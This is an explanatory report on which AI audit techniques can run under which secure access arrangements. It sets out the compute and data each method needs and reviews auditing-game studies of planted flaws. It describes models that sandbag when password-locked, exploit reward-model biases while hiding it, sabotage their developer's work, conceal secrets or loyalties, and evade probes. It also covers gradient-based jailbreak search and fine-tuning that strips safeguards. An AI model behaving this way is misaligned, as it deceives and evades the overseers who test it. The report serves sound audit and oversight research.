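# Which AI audit techniques can run under which secure access arrangement

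## What each audit technique has to compute

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system that looks for risks and checks the developer's claims about it. Most outside auditors now study large language models, programs that continue a text piece by piece. The core of each model is its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, examine its internals and change it, including by training away its safeguards. Developers of the most capable models therefore rarely give auditors a copy. They offer narrower access, such as an account on a remote interface, a service that runs particular analyses on request, a sealed hardware environment, a cryptographic protocol or a supervised desk on the company's premises.

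How much an auditor can learn under such an arrangement depends on which computations it allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reviewed the outside audits of leading proprietary models that were public at the time and found that the auditors had mainly worked from inputs and outputs. Many techniques that researchers use on open models also require reading or altering the numbers inside the model, or running training steps. An arrangement can host any technique whose minimum requirements it meets, whatever the arrangement is called.

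### From tokens to text

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example model used here for sizes has 70 billion weights (also called parameters), 80 layers, a width of 8,192, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes for every number. Meta's openly released Llama 3 70B has nearly these dimensions.

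The model first looks up each input token in a table and replaces it with a vector of 8,192 numbers. These vectors start the residual stream, which holds one vector per token that every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives 128,000 raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

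Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes for a given input. In the example model, the residual stream after one layer takes 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 16 KB, per token, and the logits take 256 KB per token. The output token itself takes 17 bits, enough to number the 128,000 entries in the vocabulary, so the text contains a very small part of what the model computes at each step.

A forward pass computes logits from tokens. It takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 140 billion per token here. A backward pass starts from a chosen quantity, such as how improbable a certain answer is under the model, and works back through the layers. It uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which that quantity would change with each earlier number. The software can stop once it has the gradient for the input vectors, or it can also compute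 a gradient for each of the 70 billion weights. Either way, it needs the activations from the forward pass in memory. A backward pass that includes the weights takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass.

### Techniques that run on forward passes

Sampling is the simplest technique, since the auditor only has to send prompts and read the model's answers. Most tests of dangerous capabilities work this way, as do most attempts to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. There are about 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens, so an auditor can find a prompt that triggers a failure but cannot prove by sampling that no such prompt exists. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

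Logits help auditors measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries. An auditor who samples needs about 300,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An auditor who can read logits can calculate its probability in one forward pass, by running the prompt and the dangerous answer through the model together and multiplying the probabilities of each answer token given everything before it. The result covers only that exact wording, so an auditor testing for a behaviour with thousands of possible phrasings still has to sample as well. Logits also reduce noise in ordinary tests. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), they let evaluators estimate the distribution of a model's performance directly, so that fewer samples give a firm result.

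Probing requires reading activations at one layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, and the auditor uses it to test whether the model internally represents some property, such as the falsity of its own statement. To build one, the auditor might run 5,000 honest and 5,000 deceptive statements through the model and record the residual stream at layer 40 on the last token of each. The recordings take up 164 MB. The auditor then fits 8,192 coefficients w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the deceptive statements and near 0 for the honest ones, where h is the recorded vector and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The finished probe returns one number per token.

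Casper and colleagues illustrate the gain with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. Sampling can only collect more answers that look even-handed. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal representations whether the user came across as conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics. However, a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complex form, and a classifier that succeeds shows only that the information is present, not that the model acts on it.

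Activation steering tests whether a representation inside the model affects its behaviour. The auditor adds a vector to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, and the remaining layers run on the altered activations. A common choice for v is the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set; α sets the strength. If behaviour shifts in the expected direction, the representation has some causal effect on it. Steering is currently used on models that recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *All Governances Papers* that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this awareness, and cites the alignment evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which used steering. The vector takes only 16 KB, but the technique needs write access to activations. A log of past activations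 is not enough, because adding a vector after layer 40 means that layers 41 to 80 must be recomputed.

Probing and steering require the auditor to choose a concept in advance, whereas training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. An SAE is a separate network that represents each activation vector as a short list of active features. The encoder computes f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder approximately reconstructs h as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, which tends to produce features that a person can interpret. With 65,536 features, the two matrices contain 1.1 billion numbers, or 2.1 GB.

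Training an SAE requires only forward passes through the audited model, because the backward passes go through the autoencoder alone. But the auditor must read activations in bulk. One layer's activations over a billion tokens take up about 16 TB, more than a hundred times the size of the model. All 80 layers would take up 1.3 petabytes, and real suites of SAEs do cover many layers. An auditor who can train the autoencoder where the model runs does not have to move any of this data.

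### Techniques that need a backward pass

A gradient-based attack tests a model's worst case by searching for an input that makes it fail. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request, and the auditor wants a 20-token string that makes the model comply when added after the request. The auditor defines a loss, L = −log P(compliant answer | request and string), and tries to lower it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, testing every replacement of a single token would take 20 × 128,000, or 2.56 million, forward passes. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate roughly how each replacement would change L. The backward pass yields gᵢ, the gradient of L with respect to the input vector at position i. Replacing token a with token b at that position changes L by approximately (e_b − e_a)·gᵢ, where e_a and e_b are the input vectors of the two tokens. The software ranks the replacements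 by this estimate, runs forward passes to compute the actual loss for the best few hundred, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

The technique needs a backward pass to the inputs and does not change the weights. The ranking uses the table of input vectors, which is 2.1 GB of the weights, so a service that returned only gradients would be of limited use to an auditor without that table. The ranking therefore has to run next to the model. A variant, the latent-space attack, perturbs activations in the middle of the model instead of the input, so it needs write access to activations as well as the backward pass.

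Auditors without gradients can run the attack on an open model and try the resulting string on the closed one, or estimate gradients from a great many queries. Casper and colleagues regard many such methods as indirect or inefficient versions of the attack with real gradients. They grant that some attacks on language models are competitive despite using only outputs, and that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks. They argue for gradients partly because gradient searches add variety by finding strings that look like gibberish, which neither a person nor a search for natural-sounding prompts would be likely to find.

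Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples the auditor chooses and can change every weight. The auditor learns what the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals or its sandbagging (performing below its ability in tests). Such training is a realistic threat, because in several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a large language model's safety measures.

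Each fine-tuning step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that computes a gradient for each weight, and an update that moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each weight takes 16 bytes of memory: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise working copy and four for each of two running averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1.1 TB, compared with 140 GB for the weights alone. Fourteen accelerator chips with 80 GB of memory each would just hold this, with no room for activations. LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, an addition of rank 16 has 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 67 million. The backward pass still runs through the layers, but most of the 1.1 TB is no longer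 needed.

Comparatively little data goes in and out. The auditor sends a file of training examples, perhaps a few megabytes, and then reads the changed model's answers. Although this is the most invasive of the seven operations, the auditor may receive only text.

### Computing on the weights and holding them

All seven techniques compute on the weights, but the auditor doesn't need to hold the weights to use any of them, because the computation can run on a machine the auditor never touches. A readable copy of the weights is a 140 GB file that can be sent over a one-gigabit line in under 20 minutes, after which the developer can't control what happens to it.

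Casper and colleagues classify access by what it lets an auditor see and do. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or token probabilities, in varying amounts. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. "De facto white-box" access lets auditors run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters, which is the only difference from full white-box access in the paper's chart of techniques against access. Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have extensive outside-the-box access but little access to the model's internals, or the reverse.

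Keeping the weight file on the developer's servers does not by itself keep the weights secret. Casper and colleagues call a ban on sharing weights neither necessary nor sufficient, because sharing a small subset is probably harmless, while the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. Suppose a service returns both the input x to a weight matrix W and the output y = Wx. In the example model, 8,192 such pairs with linearly independent inputs determine W completely. Those pairs take up 268 MB, far less than an ordinary SAE project would read.

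A secure access arrangement therefore has to specify which operations it runs, what may leave it, and who sees the auditor's code.

The operations listed above range from reading outputs to changing weights, but they don't form a strict hierarchy. For example, a service can let auditors fine-tune a model without showing them its logits, or let them read every activation without being able to change any.

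An access arrangement can restrict both the kind and the amount of data that leaves, and the same technique can require very different exports depending on where it runs. If the auditor trains the deception probe on their own machines, 164 MB of activations must leave. If the training runs where the model is hosted, only a score has to leave. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe, large-scale risks in the EU's voluntary code, which developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The full text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to harden any interface that reaches unreleased weights, and names output rate limits as one method. Such a limit could rule out exporting 16 TB of activations while allowing a probe's scores through.

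The auditor's code needs protection because a developer who sees the prompts, the probe or the fine-tuning examples can prepare the next model for them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat this as half of a two-sided problem, since the model's owner also has something to protect, and they look to cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides. An enclave, for example, is hardware that runs a program in memory the machine's operator cannot read. The *Code of Practice* takes a legal route and forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without express permission. That wording fits prompts and answers well, but it is less clear whether it covers a probe's coefficients or an analysis script.

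### Access levels and the word "appropriate"

The *Code of Practice* also requires that model evaluation teams, including external ones, have "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers), as well as the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". A developer cannot tell from this definition whether a given evaluation calls for gradients.

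Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with three access levels, each of which combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators can query the model, its training checkpoints and a version without harmlessness training. They can also read the model's chain of thought and switch safety filters on and off. AL2, the grey-box level, adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over the sampling procedure, log-probabilities and the responses of the safety filters. AL3, the white-box level, adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choice, and direct access to the filters. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third.

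Charnock and colleagues use the glossary to link their levels to the Code, matching AL1 to "best practices", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. They class white-box access as "more innovative" partly because, as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted it on a closed model. They present these matches as their own belief, which may change as practice does, and warn that best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply.

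A regulator could adopt a stricter reading. Under the same glossary, a list introduced by "including" is the minimum that a term requires, and the list under "adequate access" contains activations and gradients, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. Only the words "as appropriate" keep that list from being the minimum for every evaluation.

The table shows where each of the seven techniques falls in both schemes. The entries for Casper and colleagues give the lowest category in which their chart allows each technique. The entries for Charnock and colleagues are based on the operations they list under each level.

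| Technique | Least operation | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Read outputs | Black-box | AL1 |
| Logit analysis | Read logits | Grey-box | AL2 for log-probabilities, AL3 for full logits |
| Probing | Read activations | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| Activation steering | Write activations | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| SAE training | Read activations in bulk | De facto white-box | AL3 |
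| Gradient-based attack | Backward pass to the inputs | De facto white-box | AL3 |
| Full fine-tuning | Backward pass to the weights, and change them | De facto white-box | AL2 on custom data, AL3 with a custom loss |

The two schemes differ on fine-tuning, and each is inconsistent about its middle category. Casper and colleagues mention activations in their definition of grey-box access, but their chart places work on a model's internal mechanisms only at higher access levels. Charnock and colleagues list logits and activations as grey-box in their general taxonomy but leave them out of AL2.

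*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives a third version of the three levels, based on workshops that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held with Google's support. It moves the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2 and puts logits in AL2 too. It also includes the weights themselves in AL3, where Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and logits. "AL3 access" could therefore mean running probes on the developer's servers or having a copy of the model.

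Charnock and colleagues intend their access levels as a common vocabulary for companies, evaluators and policymakers, and tell companies that they may mix levels across model access, information and time. The three levels may be enough for a regulator who wants to know roughly how deep an evaluation went, but they are too coarse for deciding whether a technique can run. For example, AL2 includes both reading log-probabilities and fine-tuning through an API. Reading log-probabilities takes a forward pass, leaves the model unchanged and, over the whole vocabulary, sends out 256 KB per token. Fine-tuning takes a backward pass to the weights and up to 1.1 TB of memory, produces a different model, and need not send out anything except text. OpenAI has sold API fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, but an interface built for that gives an auditor no way to measure the probability of an answer that occurs once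 in 100,000 tries. An interface that returns only log-probabilities does not help an auditor who suspects sandbagging and wants to train it away. Hurel and colleagues partly separate such cases by distinguishing reading a model's internals from modifying them, but they also place logits and fine-tuning together at AL2.

The levels are also a poor guide to how much data leaves the developer's machines. A probe that runs beside the model and returns two bytes per token ranks as AL3 because it uses activations. The log-probabilities contain over a hundred thousand times as much data per token but rank one level lower.

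## Experiments that gave auditors different access

The case for deeper access rests largely on what each technique can compute. To test whether auditors who can probe or fine-tune a model find more than auditors who can only talk to it, researchers need to know what there is to find. They therefore plant a flaw in a model by fine-tuning it, give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors identify it. Researchers call the altered model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. In many recent games the auditors are AI agents, which can repeat the same audit hundreds of times.

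### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known of these games, which Anthropic ran. Anthropic planted a flaw by training a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model predicts how highly human raters would score an answer, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. Because reward models have biases, a language model can raise its score by exploiting them instead of giving better answers.

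Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure, with some simplifications, on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, and describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, add needless decimal places or urge the reader to vote. They then trained it to favour answers that exploited these biases. Finally, an automated attacker tried to make the model admit its objective, and further training on those conversations taught it not to. The researchers had left five biases out of the second stage, but the finished model exploited those too. It had apparently learned to please reward models in general, not only to exploit the biases it had been rewarded for exploiting.

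Four human teams investigated Anthropic's original model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. The teams that received the weights also received the training data, which included the documents about the biases. A team could search that data for text on reward models and read about the flaw without computing any activations. Comparing teams with and without the weights therefore can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the documents. That would take at least one team with the weights but no data, and another with the data but only chat access.

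Sampling alone also revealed information about the original model's biases. In a technique called user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's answer. Marks and colleagues found information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of these messages. When they had the model continue a text that described the assistant in the third person, the figure was 11.4 per cent. At those rates an auditor needs about 250 user messages, or 25 third-person continuations, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing text, and must then recognise it as revealing. Neither technique worked on the replication, which had nearly the same flaw, planted by a similar method. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times, and after the training against confessions the rate was close to zero.

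They also examined the replica with an existing SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They summed each feature's activation across prompts from their own training set and looked at the 20 strongest features. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when quoting a country's population or recommending a film, and also on the synthetic documents. This is encouraging for auditors who cannot collect terabytes of activations to train a new SAE for every model version. But in the ordinary Llama model the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They ran no auditing game with the replica and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

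### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game that comes closer to isolating what a technique adds, because the auditors had every model's weights throughout and only the rules on what they could do with them changed. In the game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

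Two of the five models underperformed deliberately. The red team had password-locked them, which means training a model to underperform unless its input contains a particular trigger. Supplying the trigger proves that the hidden ability exists. Cedar, made from Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on a broad range of tests, after training to match the weaker model's whole probability distribution over next tokens. Oak, also made from Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was a tool description indented by two spaces instead of four. The three benign models performed at full ability on every test, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse detectors.

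In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and train probes, but could not fine-tune the models or use gradients. It then had another 80 hours in which it could fine-tune them. To win, it had to assign at least 90 per cent credence to each sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to each benign model, with evidence that a referee could follow. The table shows its overall credence that each model was sandbagging.

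| Model | What it was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. Flipping a coin would average 2.5 correct in each phase. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its credences to meet the thresholds for winning.

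Black-box techniques misled the team most. Team members and automated tools searched transcripts for implausible mistakes and found none in Cedar, a sandbagger whose mistakes resembled those of a real weaker model. The team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. It was also almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, but Yew was the team's own trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team also tried various system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether scores would jump, but benign models often improved as much as Cedar or more. The prompts did help with Oak, whose score on the hacking exercises rose by eight percentage points. In an easier trial game, where the sandbaggers were less carefully made and the benign models had no misleading habits, black-box techniques had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

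The probes gave better evidence about Cedar than the team realised. The team trained them on activations recorded after instructing the model to play an honest or a dishonest character, then ran them on the tests. Cedar scored high across many tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. But the probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options in Baobab and Oak, and the probe on Oak failed the team's own validation check. Maple appeared deceptive when compared with the team's small baseline of ordinary conversations, but not when compared with a larger one. Because these signals conflicted, the team put little weight on the probes.

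The rules also gave probes one advantage, because the red team could train its models to evade black-box monitoring but not detectors that read activations. Earlier research has shown that models can be trained to evade such detectors, so a developer who knows an auditor's probe could make it less reliable. The game therefore provides little evidence about probes that the developer has seen.

Fine-tuning changed the blue team's verdict on Cedar. For each test, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, with the largest gains on the tests where it had been holding back the most. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other kinds of task, saw no change in the hacking score, and wrongly became less confident that Oak was holding back. When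 Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one hacking transcript, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, although its password raised the score by only 13. Fine-tuning models to stop refusing harmful requests had exposed password-locked models in earlier studies, but it improved none of the models here.

A jump in score after fine-tuning does not prove sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves they had seen. This ambiguity hardly matters to an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do. Fine-tuning on one demonstration of the right kind raised both sandbaggers to at least the level their passwords unlocked. Unlike probing, fine-tuning also works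 without access to activations.

The game did not include SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's ready-made ones on Cedar and Oak afterwards and found features for hedging, refusals and programming errors among the most active. But the top feature of the ordinary Llama model on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, so a blinded team could easily have accused an innocent model. The researchers remain divided over whether SAEs would have helped. They also added random noise to the weights, hoping to disrupt the mechanism behind the underperformance. The best score under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times elsewhere, a difference too small and inconsistent to rely on.

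### Studies in which text-only techniques did best

Two other studies compared white-box techniques with cleverer ways of sampling text, and the text techniques mostly did better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted secrets in three kinds of model. One gave hints about a word without ever saying it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, but would not reveal what they said. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. The auditor, a smaller language model, was given one exchange with the model and the output of one technique, and had to guess the secret.

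The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling both had success rates above 90 per cent for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The white-box techniques included SAEs and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. These techniques improved on a baseline in which the auditor saw only the exchange, but less than prefilling did.

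Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so there may be nothing in its activations to find. They also tested the white-box techniques on ordinary questions that required the model to use the secret. In most of these settings, the auditor did significantly better with the techniques than without them. The same techniques gave almost no benefit on the model as it was before the secret was planted, so the signal came from the secret. An auditor with access to activations therefore still needs to find prompts that make the model use its hidden knowledge.

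The secret word was an exception. Almost every technique failed when the auditor asked for the word directly, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed it in English. Prefilling worked better when the prompt asked for the word in another language. In an earlier draft, white-box techniques appeared to work very well on this model because training on a small, narrow dataset had biased its activations towards the secret. The researchers then mixed ten times as many unrelated examples into the training data to prevent this.

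AuditBench covers many more flaws. It plants 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. It plants each one using either example conversations or synthetic documents about the behaviour, and uses two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method has the model imitate answers with the confession edited out, and the harsher one also penalises the original confessions. These combinations produce 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

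The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then named ten possible behaviours. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. It did best with tools that had a second language model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and run them all. With these tools, it succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time using raw text completion (where the model continues a text outside the chat format), 53.2 per cent using user persona sampling and 51.6 per cent using prefilling. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and with the milder method against confessions,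 but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with the harsher method. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool, at 22.3 per cent overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

How the researchers set up a tool mattered more than the access it needed. Without the second model to write prompts, the same three text techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat. No white-box tool had comparable help. Three of them were the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words). These three always ran on the same 50 generic prompts, which the agent could not change, and this seriously limited their use for finding behaviours that appear only in a particular context.

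One planted behaviour, for example, was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The white-box tools did not help the agent find it, perhaps because the generic prompts rarely triggered it. With user persona sampling and the second model's help, the agent found it in 15 and 14 of 16 audits of the two versions with milder training. The model had produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to follow.

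White-box tools did help the agent audit a model trained on documents to oppose AI regulation, but they were not necessary. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, in eight with the SAE and in 14 with the activation oracle. It identified the behaviour in 15 with either prefilling or text completion when the second model wrote the prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues find that an agent can fail to use good evidence that a tool turns up. On a model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the SAE turned up features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have got more from the same output, so the success rates do not measure how much information each form of access provides. Almost nothing worked on the hardest models, which had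 learned their behaviour from conversations and undergone the harsher training. On these models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of twelve did worse than chat.

Prefilling, raw text completion and user persona sampling return only text, but an ordinary chat service may not allow them because auditors need to control the raw input, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Cywiński and colleagues class this as black-box access, but note that completing a user's turn goes beyond what standard interfaces offer. In these two studies, a fairly small extension of a text interface often helped auditors more than access to activations did.

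### Overt sabotage and narrow loyalties

Anthropic has also tested its own audit procedure on variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three variants to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher read the agent's reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and correctly identified all five models within the allotted two hours.

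The agent on its own exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, sometimes with an explicit statement of intent, but this evidence was lost in summaries and averages over thousands of conversations. The audit used only the models' behaviour, so catching the saboteurs did not require deeper access. However, Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, which they name as the experiment's main limitation.

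A flaw that rarely appears is much harder to find from text. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights that were trained to be loyal to a particular party, but only under certain conditions. Auditors were given one of four levels of information. At the lowest three levels, five static black-box techniques detected nothing in any of these models, even though auditors at the third level knew the activating condition. Auditors had to know whom the model served to detect the loyalty. Even with the fullest information, automated audits could not cleanly separate the loyal models from those without the loyalty training, and the 1.5-billion-weight model without that training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of the conversations that people checked by hand. An auditor looking for such a flaw may learn more from a tip about the beneficiary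 than from more sampling.

White-box tools also reveal more about some planted flaws than others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to recover biases that the researchers had planted in models for clinical use. Among models with a race bias, the output of the J-lens, an interpretability tool, tended to contain more information about the bias when the model was more accurate in its own domain (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, the output tended to contain less information about the bias when the model had kept more of the original model's chat quality (correlation −0.40).

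### Planted flaws and real ones

Much of this evidence comes from a single open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It is the basis of the replicated hidden-objective model, Cedar and Oak, the model with encoded instructions, and AuditBench's main results. Ready-made SAEs exist for it, which made several of the experiments practical. An outside auditor of a closed model would need the developer to supply an SAE or let the auditor train one where the model runs.

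Planting a flaw also leaves traces that a natural flaw may lack. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier research in which narrow fine-tuning changed a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Flaws that emerge gradually in ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find. Tests on planted flaws therefore probably overstate the effectiveness of white-box techniques most, as they did in the early draft by Cywiński and colleagues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that results on implanted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method and may not carry over to natural ones.

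Fine-tuning succeeded in the sandbagging game, but Cedar and Oak had been trained directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model which sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to bring up to full performance. It could do well on tasks it recognises as training and keep underperforming elsewhere. However, a model that has to reason about when to sandbag might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. The direct training of Cedar and Oak ruled out that clue.

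Audits of natural flaws avoid the artefacts, but auditors have no known answers to check their findings against. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to test whether changing a concept inside the model, such as a protected characteristic, changes the model's predictions. The method often indicated substantial bias where a conventional test of inputs and outputs showed little. To check that the bias was real, the researchers ran a different black-box test. It agreed with the steering result, which suggests that better-chosen inputs could also reveal the bias.

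The games with human auditors were also very small. Four teams played the hidden-objective game. One blue team examined ten models across AISI's trial and final games, which was too few for Taylor and colleagues to estimate detection rates. AuditBench has a larger sample, but its main results reflect how well one small agent used the tools.

Neither the AISI blue team nor the auditors in the secret-knowledge study and AuditBench used gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, or token probabilities to measure how often a rare answer would occur. The case for giving auditors access to gradients or token probabilities therefore still rests on what these methods can do in principle and on tests outside these studies.

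## A remote API that returns text and token probabilities

The simplest access arrangement is a remote API (application programming interface), which developers already sell to the public. A customer's program sends a prompt over the internet and receives the model's answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor needs only an account and enough money for the queries.

API access supports most audits that work from text alone. The auditor can repeat a prompt thousands of times, score the model on tasks with known solutions, or search its conversations for flattery, sabotage and other unwanted behaviour, as the agent in AuditBench did. Some APIs also show the model's chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues note that this helps evaluators tell a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's abilities. If the API also returns token probabilities,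 the auditor can do a limited form of logit analysis.

### Counting answers and reading probabilities

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who samples 10,000 answers has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. In 30,000 samples it should appear about three times, but if it appears exactly three times, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. Measuring the rate to within about 20 per cent takes roughly a million samples.

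The auditor can avoid the counting by multiplying token probabilities. If the answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.002, 0.1 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. APIs generally report the natural logarithms of these numbers, called log-probabilities or logprobs. The auditor adds these together: −6.2 − 2.3 − 0.7 = −9.2.

Token probabilities also make ordinary capability tests more precise. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of picking the right letter on each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, sampling one answer per question gives a score with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. An auditor who reads the probability of the right letter instead removes that error, leaving only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such efficiency gains could partly make up for a short evaluation period.

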